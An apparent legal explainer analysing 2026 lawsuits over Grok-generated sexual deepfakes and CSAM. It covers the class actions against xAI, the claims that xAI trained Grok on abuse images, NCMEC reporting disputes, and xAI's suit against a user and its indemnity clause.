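X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), effective from 9 October, gives examples of the affiliated companies that its dispute rules cover, adds arbitration as a fallback if the Texas courts are unavailable, and updates the wording on waiving class actions and jury trials. X's terms have barred users from joining class actions since November 2024. An X user who has never opened Grok may therefore face a stronger argument that a claim against xAI belongs in Texas, but someone without an X account would not.

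### The rulings in the class action

xAI first tried to make the plaintiffs use their real names. Its lawyers argued in May that, with the picture itself under seal, there was "nothing inherently stigmatizing" about disclosing that a deepfake of someone existed, as *xAI Asks Court to Strip Alleged Grok Deepfake Nudes Victims of Anonymity* reported. They also said that pseudonyms would complicate interviews with witnesses and raise costs.

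Judge P. Casey Pitts rejected this on 30 July. Internet Cases' *Nudified deepfake victims in suit against xAI can remain anonymous* (2026) sets out his reasons. He found the plaintiffs' fear of retaliation reasonable because Grok's public critics had commonly faced harassment. He also found the plaintiffs particularly vulnerable because people who learned their names could use Grok to make more images of them. Publicity could also lead strangers to the existing pictures.

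Against that, xAI had shown little harm to its defence. It could still learn the plaintiffs' identities during the exchange of evidence, and the judge could require full names at trial. People with a similar claim may be more willing to bring it if they can keep their names out of public filings. The ruling does not address whether xAI is liable.

xAI then asked Pitts to move the case to Texas and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. Federal law requires a pause in some civil suits over injury to a child while a criminal case about the same events is under way. That could plausibly apply to Roe, who alleges that a man since arrested on CSAM charges used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a minor. It is difficult to see how it would apply to the three X users, whose complaints concern public posts by @grok.

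On 28 September Pitts refused both requests, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. St. Clair had lost the same argument about Texas three months earlier, but she had conceded seeing the terms, while these plaintiffs disputed agreeing to them. Transferring only the X users' claims would also have split the case between two states.

By early December neither St. Clair's case nor the class action had produced a reported ruling on a motion to dismiss.

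## March to August 2026: suits over sexual images of children

All eleven claims in the women's class action rest on state law. People whose childhood photographs were turned into CSAM can also sue under Masha's Law, but they must allege that xAI itself committed federal crimes.

Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI on 16 March in *Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp.* (No. 5:26-cv-02246), a proposed class action in the Northern District of California. According to the complaint by their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser, an anonymous Instagram user warned Jane Doe 1 in December 2025 that someone she knew was sharing sexual images of her on Discord, a chat service. The Discord server also held images of at least 18 other girls, many from her school. Police arrested the suspect, who had been friendly with Doe 1, later that month. In February they told the other two plaintiffs that he had images of them too. He had allegedly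 traded the images of Doe 1 for sexual material showing other children.

### The federal claims

The teenagers bring their first three claims, for production, distribution and possession, under Masha's Law, section 2255 of title 18 of the US Code. The production claim covers knowingly making an altered sexual picture of an identifiable child with intent to distribute it. The teenagers argue that their photographs were lawful when the user uploaded them and became CSAM only on xAI's servers, and that xAI intended to distribute the result because it sends users what they ask for. The distribution claim covers sending the finished image to the user, and the possession claim covers the time, however short, that the image was on the servers.

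Courts have already applied this law to altered photographs. In *Doe v. Boland* (2012), which the teenagers cite, a federal appeals court upheld awards of $150,000 each to two girls after a lawyer edited ordinary pictures of them into sexual ones for use as courtroom exhibits. That lawyer had made the pictures himself and knew what they showed, whereas nobody alleges that an xAI employee looked at the images of the Tennessee girls.

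The teenagers rely on a more general kind of knowledge. They argue that nobody can reliably stop a model that makes sexual images of adults from making them of children, so xAI knew that CSAM would follow when it allowed sexual images of adults. A court could accept all of this and still conclude that xAI knew only of a risk.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with the teenagers' own list of safeguards, which includes output filters. If those filters work, a company can allow adult content without making CSAM inevitable. The teenagers' lawyers can answer that filters reduce the number of such images and only a ban on all sexual content eliminates them, but that answer makes xAI's choice look more like a judgment about acceptable risk than a knowing crime.

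Some of the plaintiffs' evidence of what xAI knew also came too late for their case. They cite a researcher who reviewed 800 archived links to Grok Imagine content and found that slightly under 10% appeared to include CSAM, but Wired published that finding in January 2026, after the Tennessee arrest. It is stronger evidence of what xAI should have known when later victims' images were made.

Victims who prove a violation can recover their legal fees on top of a fixed sum. The complaint gives that sum as $150,000 "per victim" in one paragraph and "per violation" two paragraphs later. For three plaintiffs with three claims each, the total would be $450,000 if counted per victim and $1.35 million if counted per violation. The plaintiffs' lawyers estimate that the class includes at least thousands of minors. With only 2,000 members, xAI would owe $300 million even if the sum were counted per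 victim.

Some members of that class might not qualify. The March definition covers anyone whose childhood image Grok altered into a "sexualized" picture, but the criminal statutes require sexually explicit conduct. Nudity alone may not meet that test, so the teenagers argue that the poses make their images explicit.

The fourth federal claim, under the trafficking statute, is that someone obtained the girls for a commercial sex act, namely the production and trading of CSAM. This seems a stretch for a picture generated from a yearbook photograph, since nobody obtained the girl herself. The alleged trading of images does at least satisfy the commercial element.

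### The nine state-law claims

The fifth claim, under California's likeness statute, looks weak because the images allegedly circulated among abusers and had no clear link to xAI's sales. In the sixth, for unfair competition, the teenagers cite the four federal violations as the "unlawful" acts and seek a court order and the repayment of revenue. If the federal claims fail, they would have to show that xAI's practices were unfair even without those violations.

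The seventh and eighth claims are the two versions of design defect. The lawyers plead that the people who made CSAM "used Grok as intended", to rule out the defence that a customer misused the product in a way nobody could foresee. They overstate the case, because xAI's rules forbid CSAM. The teenagers probably need to prove only that the misuse was foreseeable, and xAI's marketing helps them there. In August 2025 Musk defended Spicy Mode by comparing it to the contest between VHS and Betamax videotapes, apparently alluding to the pornography available on VHS.

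The ninth claim, negligent undertaking, applies to someone who takes on a protective task and does it badly. The lawyers say the girls relied on xAI to prevent CSAM, which is hard to believe because the girls had no particular reason to think about Grok's safeguards. The lawyers also allege that xAI's carelessness increased the danger, an argument that doesn't depend on what the girls believed.

The tenth claim, negligence per se, treats the breach of a safety statute as evidence of carelessness. The statute here requires online services to report suspected CSAM to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such reports. The eleventh and twelfth claims seek compensation for emotional distress that xAI caused carelessly or intentionally, and the thirteenth is public nuisance. These three largely repeat the same facts, although the distress is well documented. One girl needed medical help to sleep, and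 another needed special arrangements at school.

The harm will also recur, because investigators have entered the girls' files in a national database and NCMEC will notify the girls whenever the files turn up in a criminal case.

### The comparison with other AI companies

The negligence and design claims depend heavily on what competitors do. The safeguards the teenagers list include filters, outside testing, watermarks, the removal of reported images within 48 hours, and hash matching, which compares pictures with the digital fingerprints of known CSAM. They name Google, OpenAI, Midjourney and Runway as makers of well-known image or video generators, and allege that xAI "did not use any of the industry standard methods".

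That allegation is too broad. In the same complaint, the teenagers list instructions against abuse content as one of the standard methods and then acknowledge that Grok has one against CSAM. They would do better to argue that xAI's safeguards were weak, which the Reuters tests in January support.

xAI's competitors also have a worse record than the complaint suggests. According to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), a report by NPR, Google and OpenAI also updated their image tools in 2025 in ways that let users strip people down to bikinis. By July 2026 both companies' chatbots refused a simple request of that kind, while a free version of Grok returned an error. xAI can therefore argue that it wasn't the only company to make this mistake. The teenagers can answer that their case concerns full nudity and CSAM, and that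 xAI chose to sell explicit content when its main rivals did not.

Courts would treat even a clear industry standard only as evidence of what a careful company would do. A jury could still find the whole industry careless or decide that one company had a good reason to differ.

### Images made through another company's app

The Tennessee suspect used an app other than Grok on his phone. Police told one plaintiff's mother that the app ran on xAI's technology. The teenagers' lawyers, who do not name the app, infer that its owner had bought access to Grok.

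Under an arrangement like that, the app sends the photograph and the request to xAI's servers, where Grok generates the image and returns it through the app. AI companies have a commercial reason to work this way, since a customer who received the model itself could copy it. If this is what happened, xAI made and sent the image much as it would have in its own app. The app's owner might have to reimburse xAI under their contract, but a girl who never signed that contract could still sue xAI.

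The licensing arrangement makes it harder to prove what xAI knew, because xAI may see only a business customer's account and not the person behind a request. The lawyers call the app a "cut-out" that xAI used to shield itself from liability, but licensing revenue would explain the arrangement just as well.

Licensing Grok also limits xAI's ability to sue users, because someone who generates CSAM through another company's app may never have accepted xAI's terms of service.

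The evidence that this app had a licence is weak. To show that xAI sells such access, the lawyers cite its 28 January 2026 announcement of a Grok Imagine service for developers, which named five customers. The announcement came about a month after the arrest. xAI may well have sold access to image generation earlier, but the announcement doesn't establish that.

### The amended complaint of 7 July

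On 7 July, a week before xAI sued Harwood, the teenagers' lawyers filed a new version of the complaint that further weakened the licensing theory. They added Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image models, as a defendant and, according to Michigan Public, now alleged that the app in Tennessee "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools". An app can offer more than one model, so both versions of the complaint could be true. If the app used only Stability AI's models, the three original plaintiffs would have no claim against xAI over their own images.

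Stability AI's position is different because anyone can download its open-weight models and run them on their own computers. The company generally doesn't see what people ask for, so the argument about images made on a company's servers doesn't apply to it. The claims against it concern what it trained its models on and how it released them.

CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* (2026) reports the allegation that Stability AI knew the first version of Stable Diffusion was trained on CSAM. A 2023 Stanford study found CSAM in the training dataset, but the study came out after that version's release, so it can't by itself prove what the company knew at the time.

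The plaintiffs have better evidence on design, because they can point to a safer design that Stability AI had already released. The company filtered sexual material out of the training data for version 2, then allegedly loosened the restrictions after users complained. Stability AI told NPR that any suggestion that safety was not a top priority was "categorically wrong".

The amended complaint also added two plaintiffs whose allegations connect to xAI much more directly. Lieff Cabraser (2026) said that in both cases adult men had used Grok's own app. Jane Doe 5, from Wisconsin, was 14 in the graduation photograph that a classmate's relative allegedly used. Police arrested and charged the relative.

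Jane Doe 4, a woman in her twenties from Wyoming, alleges that her stepfather made about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one photograph of her at age 11, and traded them online. He died by suicide two days after investigators searched his devices and charged him. Doe 4's lawyers say investigators told her he chose Grok because it was more responsive to his requests than other models.

The 7,000 images matter for liability because one person allegedly sent the same kind of request thousands of times. xAI attributes failures to users who defeat its safeguards. That explains an occasional image better than thousands, since a company that monitors for abuse has many chances to notice a pattern. A court would probably not award $150,000 for every image, because the total would be $1.05 billion for Doe 4 alone.

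The new version of the complaint proposes two nationwide classes, one against each company, and subclasses for Tennessee. By early December no ruling in the case had become public. xAI could still ask the court to pause the case during criminal proceedings, a request Judge Pitts refused in the women's class action. The rule on such pauses fits Doe 5 and the Tennessee plaintiffs better than it fitted most of those women, but it should not affect Doe 4, because nobody can prosecute her stepfather.

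### xAI's reports to NCMEC

Doe 4 also accuses xAI of obstructing the investigation. According to her lawyers, xAI sent NCMEC a single report about her stepfather, in February 2026, after he made an especially violent request. The report included the original, innocent photograph of her but none of the images Grok had generated. It also omitted his IP address, which helps police locate a suspect. Investigators repeatedly asked xAI for the address, but it allegedly never answered, which delayed them for weeks.

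xAI may have attached only the photograph because a filter blocked the request that led to the report, so Grok generated no image in response. That would not explain the absence of the thousands of earlier images, which xAI either had not detected or did not send.

The report may also hurt xAI, which can plausibly say that it doesn't know what millions of users are doing but evidently knew about one request from this man. If he went on using Grok afterwards, the plaintiffs could argue that xAI had specific knowledge of him from that date, which is much closer to what the criminal statutes require. If he had already stopped, a better report might have sped up the arrest and limited the trading, but it couldn't have prevented any of the images from being made.

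The lawyers present Doe 4's experience as part of a pattern. They say NCMEC had found by early 2026 that police could not act on 90% of xAI's reports because xAI "declined to include user information". The figure comes from a letter that NCMEC sent on 16 March to Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. The committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarises the letter and puts the share of xAI's 2025 reports "originally deemed inactionable" at more than 90%. xAI submitted over 135,000 reports that year, so more than 120,000 were affected.

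According to the same summary, xAI later resubmitted all of its past reports with fuller information, including locations. NCMEC also published a list of companies whose 2025 reports lacked location information at least half the time, and xAI isn't on it. The lawyers' figure is genuine, but it describes reports that xAI had since corrected, and their statement omits the correction.

xAI and NCMEC give different accounts of how the correction came about. In xAI's reply to Grassley of 22 April, Fernández (2026), its head of government affairs for the Americas, wrote that NCMEC raised the problem in late 2025 and that xAI "promptly arranged a live meeting". By 10 January it had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users. In the committee's summary, NCMEC met xAI's staff and then had to take the matter to X Corp., which intervened. Both could be accurate, though "promptly" is not the impression that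 NCMEC's version leaves.

Fernández also wrote that "every report submitted in 2026 contains the enhanced dataset", defined as names, email addresses and phone numbers where available. Fernández added, without giving a date, that xAI had "also" begun to include IP addresses. This seems to contradict Doe 4, whose stepfather's report dates from February, but a February report with a name and no IP address would fit both accounts. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), NCMEC told Grassley in August that xAI's reporting had improved, but even then it credited the company with including location information in "the majority of reports".

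The plaintiffs face a legal difficulty because a poor report may still be lawful. In a letter to NCMEC, Grassley (2026) quoted the centre's statement that "there are no legal requirements" on what information a company's report must include. That undermines the claim of negligence per se, which requires the violation of a statute, at least for the reports xAI did send. The plaintiffs could still claim that xAI failed to report CSAM it knew about.

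Whether xAI was legally required to respond to the investigators' unanswered requests depends on what kind they were. A company must obey a warrant or a valid subpoena, but it can generally decline an informal request for a user's data. Fernández wrote that xAI works with police "pursuant to appropriate legal process", while the plaintiffs' lawyers refer only to "repeated requests". xAI did not respond when NPR and CyberScoop asked about the amended complaint.

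xAI says users should face the consequences of what they generate, but police often can't identify an anonymous user without the company's records. When the records arrive late or incomplete, the user may escape those consequences.

### The suit over training data

On 26 August a survivor of child sexual abuse filed another proposed class action against xAI in the Northern District of California. Her abuser recorded the abuse when she was a small child, and the recordings have circulated online since at least the early 2000s. According to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos to train* (2026), she alleges that xAI trained Grok on real abuse images and that Grok has since generated new images of her. She is suing under Masha's Law on behalf of thousands of people and seeks damages and an order to prevent further images.

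Unlike the other claims in the litigation, the training claim concerns something xAI allegedly did before any user typed a prompt. To train a model, a company collects pictures, copies them to its servers and runs them through the model, deciding at each step what to keep. If the pictures included CSAM, xAI possessed it whether or not Grok ever produced an illegal image, and arguing that users are responsible for what they ask for would not answer the claim.

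Users might still be involved indirectly. The survivor points out that Grok's terms treat posts on X as training material, so xAI may have trained on CSAM that someone else had posted there. The person who posted it would have committed a crime, but xAI would have made its own decision to train on posts without removing such material. However, the terms show only that xAI reserved the right to use posts, not which posts it used or what it filtered out first.

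Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reported that she also alleges xAI trains Grok on Grok's own output, including abusive images. If so, a user requested the first image, but xAI chose to keep it and use it again. This allegation may overlap with the one about X posts, since every picture the @grok account publishes is a post on X.

Her evidence so far doesn't clearly indicate that Grok was trained on images of her abuse. She says that known hash values of those images have turned up in deepfakes made with Grok. A hash identifies a particular file or, with more tolerant methods, a close copy of it. If a model had learned from the old images and generated an entirely new one, the new image would not normally match. A match would more likely mean that a user had uploaded an old image and Grok had edited it. That would be a serious failure of xAI's safeguards,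 but it would also involve a user's actions. AFP's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026) describes the accusation as using decades-old images to generate new ones, which could mean either training or editing.

The allegation is still plausible, because xAI has said that it trained its 2024 image model on billions of examples from the internet, and the Stanford researchers found CSAM in a dataset gathered the same way. They could check that dataset because it was public. To check xAI's training data, the survivor would need a court to order the company to compare it with the hashes of known abuse images.

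Amazon's experience suggests that automated matches from such a comparison would need human review before they proved much against xAI, and that even a small share of real matches could cover many victims. In 2025 Amazon sent NCMEC about 1.1 million reports from scans of material for AI training. It later found that 99.6% were false alarms, though 4,376 were confirmed CSAM.

She would still have to prove that xAI knew what it had. An automated crawler can collect an illegal picture without anyone at the company realising. Her best answer is probably that companies can check pictures against lists of hashes of known illegal images, and that a company that deliberately avoids finding out can sometimes count as knowing.

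The fixed damages are especially useful to her because strangers have been sharing the recordings for more than twenty years, and she could hardly separate the harm xAI caused from the harm everyone else caused.

xAI did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment on the suit. As with the teenagers' case, no ruling had surfaced by early December, and no court had approved the class.

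## July 2026: xAI sues Terry Harwood

The teenagers' lawyers expanded their case against xAI on 7 July 2026. On 14 July, xAI filed a 12-page complaint against Terry Wayne Harwood, a 67-year-old from Gray Court, South Carolina. There is no public evidence that the expanded case prompted xAI's suit, which the company could have filed at any time after Harwood's arrest became public in March. xAI did not immediately respond to Brittain's request for comment.

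The two complaints describe Grok differently. According to Ars Technica's *Lawsuit* (2026), the teenagers' lawyers allege that Grok made thousands of images of Jane Doe 4 before any request led to a report. xAI alleges that Grok refused Harwood many times and that he worked around the refusals. Both accounts could be true, since a filter that catches one wording can miss another.

### The choice of court

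xAI filed in the Wichita Falls Division of the Northern District of Texas. The case went to Judge Reed O'Connor, who also has the St. Clair suit, as Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* reported. Most federal courts assign cases to judges at random, but this district assigns them according to the division where the plaintiff files, Fortune explains. A company that picks its division therefore has a fair idea of which judge it will get.

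Harwood lives several states away. A court generally can't make someone from another state defend a suit unless that person has a real connection to the court's state or has agreed to be sued there. xAI's easiest argument is probably that Harwood agreed to this by accepting the forum selection clause in Grok's terms.

But xAI changed that clause on 10 April 2026, after Harwood's alleged use of Grok had ended. The earlier version required disputes to be brought exclusively in courts in Tarrant County, which is in the same federal district but in its Fort Worth Division. Unless the new version somehow applies to him, Harwood could argue that xAI sued in the wrong division. He would gain little, since the case would stay in northern Texas, and he would lose the objection if he didn't raise it early.

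### What xAI alleges

Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026) reports that the complaint opens with a screenshot of Musk's post warning users against making illegal content. *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* (Maruf, 2026) dates the post to 6 January. The post isn't part of the contract, so it adds nothing to the claim for breach. According to Engadget, xAI alleges that Harwood uploaded photographs to two accounts between 8 December 2025 and 18 February 2026, so the post could at most suggest that he had a warning for the later part of that period.

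xAI calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", a description its critics dispute. It then alleges that Harwood "opened multiple xAI accounts using false identities" and uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children. He allegedly "designed misleading prompts" to get sexual versions of them. The Next Web quotes xAI's account of what followed: Grok declined because the requests broke its content rules, and Harwood "repeatedly submitted further prompts, with alterations". In one example, Grok refused a sexual request about a photograph of a clothed girl of about 10 or 11, and he allegedly kept trying.

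These allegations are in tension. If Grok can refuse a user's request, the user doesn't fully control it, and xAI has some control over what it generates. But xAI needs to cite the refusals because they are its best evidence that Harwood knew he was breaking the rules.

Press accounts differ on which images Harwood allegedly succeeded in making. Brittain writes that he "tried" to make explicit images from the photographs and that he created sexual images of adults. Techdirt quotes xAI's allegation that he "manipulated Grok to create CSAM". The Verge's *xAI sues a man for using Grok to generate CSAM ‘deepfakes’* reports xAI's claim that Grok generated or altered "at least some" of the images behind the criminal charges.

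xAI has therefore told a federal court that its own product made CSAM. Exactly six months earlier, Musk had denied knowing of any naked images of minors that Grok had generated. The two statements can both be true, because xAI may have learned of these images later and because CSAM doesn't always involve nudity. But xAI will now find it hard to argue in the teenagers' case that Grok doesn't produce such material. Plaintiffs can generally use a company's own court filings as evidence against it.

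They could also ask what xAI did after each refusal. If it suspended Harwood's first account and he opened the second under another name, the company looks reasonably diligent. If it left both accounts open for ten weeks, the refusals look more like warnings that xAI ignored.

xAI told Canada's Privacy Commissioner that it had extended its new protections to Grok's app and website on 14 January, but it alleges that Harwood continued for another five weeks. During those weeks, Reuters reporters were still getting sexualised images of adults with plain requests. So Harwood may not have needed much ingenuity to get the pictures of adults, although xAI's safeguards against images of children may have been stronger.

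### The rules and the four requests

xAI cites four prohibitions from its terms of service and acceptable use policy. They forbid:

- violating a person's privacy or right of publicity;
- undressing real people or otherwise altering their likeness to put them in a sexual context;
- depicting people's likenesses pornographically;
- sexualising or exploiting children.

A user can break the first three without committing a crime. xAI could in principle bring the same kind of claim against someone who made a legal but humiliating picture of an adult, if it could show a loss.

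xAI first has to show that Harwood agreed to its terms. A month after xAI sued him, the judge in *Skaggs* found that Grok's screens gave users too little notice of the terms, as Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reported. O'Connor doesn't have to follow that ruling, and xAI can point out that Harwood allegedly signed up twice. But if Harwood saw the same screens, he could make the same argument, and without a contract the suit would probably fail. Using false names would not help him much, since a person who accepts a contract under an invented name is usually still bound by it. xAI would only have to prove that he was the person behind the accounts.

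xAI wants four things from the court, according to a passage of the complaint that a reader posted under Techdirt's article. It first asks for a declaration that Harwood broke its rules. A declaration binds only the parties to the case, so it would not stop anyone in Harwood's alleged pictures from suing xAI, or decide whether xAI was also at fault.

xAI also wants the court to enforce the indemnity clause, under which Harwood would pay the company's costs if those people did sue. Techdirt knew of no such suit in July, so xAI was asking the court to allocate a bill that might never arrive.

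The third request is for an injunction to stop Harwood from opening more accounts or getting around the safeguards. xAI can already suspend accounts, but it says he used false identities, and suspensions don't work well against someone who does that. An injunction would let a judge punish him if he came back, though it wouldn't help xAI recognise him.

Finally, xAI wants damages, including its legal fees, but hasn't named an amount. A contract dispute between parties from different states normally qualifies for federal court only if more than $75,000 is at stake, so xAI presumably values its claims above that.

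Proving such a loss may be difficult. xAI says Harwood exposed it to "significant legal risk and reputational damage", but a risk of being sued isn't yet a loss. Grok had already publicly posted millions of sexualised images on X, and a court would probably struggle to separate the damage to xAI's reputation from what one man did in his own accounts. South Carolina's announcement of his arrest didn't mention Grok, so the public probably first learned of his connection to it from xAI's own lawsuit.

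If Texas law governs the contract, xAI could recover reasonable legal fees from Harwood if it wins its claim for breach, an exception to the usual American rule that each side pays its own. But it generally has to win some damages first, so a declaration alone that Harwood broke the terms would not be enough.

### xAI's enforcement figures

To show that it takes abuse seriously, xAI gives its enforcement totals for 2026: 52,222 suspended accounts and 73,604 reports to NCMEC, which it says led to "(at least) 244 arrests". The Next Web notes that xAI disclosed these figures itself, in a lawsuit it chose to bring.

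The 73,604 reports xAI sent in the 195 days to 14 July 2026 don't show that it was reporting more than before. They average about 377 a day, compared with roughly 370 a day in 2025, when it sent more than 135,000. The 2026 figure may include some older reports that xAI resubmitted in January with fuller information, in which case fewer than 73,604 were new.

A report can concern an existing abuse image that someone uploaded, a request that Grok refused, or a new image that Grok made. The total counts all three together, but they bear very differently on xAI's liability. Many refused requests would be good evidence for xAI, while many new images would help the people suing it.

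Reports to NCMEC also concern children, so they are almost no evidence of how xAI handles sexual images of women who never agreed to them. Some of the 52,222 suspensions may cover such cases, but xAI gives no breakdown. It also can't count the users it never caught. One person could have held several of the suspended accounts, and xAI itself says Harwood had at least two accounts.

There was about one arrest for every 300 reports. The low ratio isn't necessarily xAI's fault, because several reports can concern one suspect, some suspects live in countries where the police do little, and investigations take months. Police also don't have to tell a company when they arrest somebody, which is presumably why xAI says "at least". But some suspects may have been arrested mainly because of another company's report, and an arrest isn't a conviction.

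The figures also don't show whether the reports were useful. xAI says it has fixed the gaps that made most of its 2025 reports unusable at first, but Jane Doe 4's lawyers describe an incomplete report from February. Deepfake Watch (2026) found it strange that xAI would cite this record in its own favour. A better test of xAI's enforcement would be how long abusive accounts stayed open and how many images their owners made in that time.

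### The criminal case

Investigators arrested Harwood on 26 February, eight days after the last upload that xAI alleges. They found him through reports that NCMEC had passed on, according to the South Carolina Attorney General's 9 March announcement, *Four Upstate men arrested on Child Sexual Abuse Material charges* (2026). The announcement does not name the company that made those reports. If xAI made them, the arrest would support the company's claim that its reporting works.

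The state charged Harwood with three counts of second-degree and five counts of third-degree sexual exploitation of a minor. In South Carolina, the second-degree offence covers distributing CSAM, among other things, and the third-degree offence covers possessing it. Each count carries up to ten years in prison. Investigators say he possessed and distributed CSAM. No court has found that he did, though Engadget reports it as fact, and the attorney general stressed that the law presumes all the defendants innocent. The announcement also named three other men in unrelated cases.

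The criminal case and xAI's suit only partly overlap. None of the eight charges concerns images of adults, so even if Harwood were convicted on every count, xAI would still have to prove its claims about those images. An acquittal wouldn't clear Harwood of breaking the contract, because civil cases have a lower standard of proof.

The criminal charges make it harder for Harwood to defend himself against xAI, because anything he says in the civil case could help the prosecutors. He can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate him, but in a civil case, unlike a criminal one, the court may hold his silence against him. He could ask O'Connor to pause xAI's suit until the prosecution ends. xAI would find it hard to object, since it asked for a pause of that kind in the women's class action.

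No report of a plea, a trial or a verdict had appeared by early December.

### Whether the suit was a first

The Next Web said the suit was understood to be the first by an AI company against a user over what the company's own system produced, and Tech Brew called it "likely the first". Brittain and Maruf called it one of the first.

The closest precedent is probably a suit Microsoft filed in 2024. Tech Brew reports that Microsoft accused a group of stealing API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a paid service. The group allegedly used them to access DALL-E, an image generator Microsoft offered through its cloud business, and make harmful images, including non-consensual intimate images of celebrities.

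Both companies went to court over sexual images that their own services had generated. But Microsoft alleged that the people it sued had broken into its service, and a company in that position can blame the intruders without saying much about how it treats ordinary customers. Harwood allegedly used accounts he had opened himself, and Tech Brew saw no evidence that he hacked anything. xAI therefore faces a question that Microsoft could largely avoid, which is how much an AI company can demand from a customer who typed in requests and received what he asked for.

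xAI had also sued a user before. In January it took St. Clair to the same court for breaking the same terms of service, Law360 reported, although that dispute is only about where she sued. The Next Web's headline, which calls the Harwood case xAI's first lawsuit against a user, is therefore wrong. The narrower claim may well be right: no earlier case has come to light in which an AI company sued its own account holder over the images he made.

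Tech Brew suggested that a win for xAI could set a precedent for holding users responsible. The effect would be modest at first, because other courts don't have to follow a trial judge's ruling, and nobody seriously doubts that a user who makes CSAM is responsible for it.

### The state of the docket

By early December there was no public report that xAI had served Harwood with the complaint, that he had answered it, or that O'Connor had entered a default or a judgment. In July The Next Web reported that Harwood had not publicly responded. CNN contacted the lawyer defending him on the criminal charges. That lawyer doesn't necessarily represent him against xAI, and defendants in civil suits have no general right to a free lawyer.

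Federal rules normally give a plaintiff 90 days to serve a complaint, so xAI's deadline was in mid-October. A defendant then usually has 21 days to answer, or 60 if he waives formal service. Unless xAI obtained more time or the court paused the case, Harwood's answer was due by early November if xAI served him formally, but it could be due as late as about 11 December if he waived formal service.

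If Harwood missed the deadline, xAI could ask the court clerk to record a default and then ask O'Connor for judgment. O'Connor would still have to decide whether the facts xAI alleges justify each request, and xAI would have to prove the amount of its losses.

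## Whether the indemnity clause can make a user pay for suits against xAI

xAI wants Judge O'Connor to enforce the indemnity clause, so that Harwood would have to cover its losses and legal costs if anyone in his alleged pictures sued the company. The request will probably fail, at least against a defendant who contests it. xAI's terms choose Texas law, and Texas doesn't let a company pass on the cost of its own fault through wording as general as this.

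### The wording

According to the complaint, as Techdirt quotes it, a user must "indemnify, defend, and hold harmless" xAI and its affiliates, officers, directors, employees and agents. This duty arises from using the service, the user's "User Content or Outputs", breaking the terms or any law, or third-party claims that result from these.

That wording doesn't match the terms xAI published before or after Harwood's alleged use of Grok. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025), effective from 9 June 2025, lists fewer triggers: using Grok and its output, the user's input, and any violation of the terms. It also protects xAI's parent companies, suppliers, licensors and contractors. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), effective from 10 April, repeats the clause word for word. So does SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which xAI issued under its new name in October.

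Harwood allegedly used Grok between December 2025 and February 2026, when the November 2025 version of the terms was in force. *xAI Adds Grokipedia, Tightens Legal Protections in New Terms* (Zhu, 2025) describes that update without mentioning indemnity. The clause is identical in the versions before and after it, so the November version probably contained it too. xAI could have rewritten the clause in November and restored the old text in April, but that would be odd. The complaint's wording also treats "User Content" and "Outputs" separately, whereas xAI's terms define user content to include output, so that wording may come from another document.

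xAI has to prove the contract that Harwood actually accepted, so a misquotation would give him an easy objection. A judge might well let xAI correct it. If he opened his accounts before November, xAI would also have to show that he accepted the update, a question on which Goldman told KQED that courts are "inconsistent".

Either wording would protect X Corp. as an affiliate and Musk as an officer. But the published terms exclude Grok on X, which has its own terms. The @grok account on X was the main source of the images that caused the scandal. Someone who asked that account to undress a stranger therefore did not agree to indemnify xAI under this clause.

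### Who answers for the output

xAI made users responsible for output well before the scandal. Diffchecker's *xAI Terms of Service Diff* shows that in January 2025 the terms already gave users ownership of the output and made them responsible for its legality. By April 2026 xAI had added that users "accept liability" for it. The October version goes further: SpaceXSI is "not responsible for User Content", and the user bears any resulting costs.

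These sentences divide responsibility only between xAI and its user, and a user's ownership of a picture is weak evidence of who made it. xAI also has a permanent right to use and publish the same output for any purpose, so it keeps much of the benefit while assigning the liability to the user.

### Defending and indemnifying

The clause contains a duty to defend xAI and a duty to indemnify it. The duty to defend starts when somebody sues xAI, and it covers lawyers' fees even if the claim turns out to be baseless. The duty to indemnify covers a judgment or settlement that xAI has to pay. An ordinary user could therefore owe a ruinous sum in lawyers' fees even if xAI wins the case.

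Texas courts generally read indemnity clauses as covering claims by third parties, so xAI would struggle to use this one to recover the cost of suing Harwood himself. The complaint's version of the clause lists third-party claims separately, which gives xAI some basis for arguing that the other triggers extend beyond those claims.

Even without an indemnity clause, Texas law generally lets a negligent defendant who has paid more than its share of the damages recover the excess from another wrongdoer. The clause mostly adds a right to recover xAI's own share, plus its legal fees. Texas courts are most suspicious of indemnity for a defendant's own share.

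### A claim nobody has brought

Federal courts decide only actual disputes. In *Orix Credit Alliance v. Wolfe* (2000), the federal appeals court that covers Texas explained that a threatened lawsuit can be enough, but only if the threat is specific and concrete. If nobody has sued xAI over Harwood's alleged pictures, he has no suit to defend. The duty to indemnify arises even later, because under the Texas Supreme Court's decision in *Ingersoll-Rand v. Valero Energy* (1999), a right to indemnity against liability matures when that liability becomes fixed, usually through a judgment.

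xAI can answer that Texas allows a defendant to raise indemnity early to avoid a second lawsuit. That rule works best when the first lawsuit already exists. The company might therefore point to the Tennessee teenagers' case, because their proposed nationwide class could include children in Harwood's alleged pictures. But the members of a proposed class aren't parties until a court approves it, and no court has.

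The children also have no deadline to sue under Masha's Law, since Congress removed the time limit for new claims in 2022. xAI could argue that it will therefore face the threat of a suit indefinitely. A judge might reply that this is a reason to wait, because the claim could arrive in twenty years or never. O'Connor has to consider whether the indemnity request is premature even if Harwood doesn't raise it, since the question concerns the court's power to decide. He could dismiss the request on that ground and still hear the claim that Harwood broke the terms.

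### Cover for xAI's own negligence

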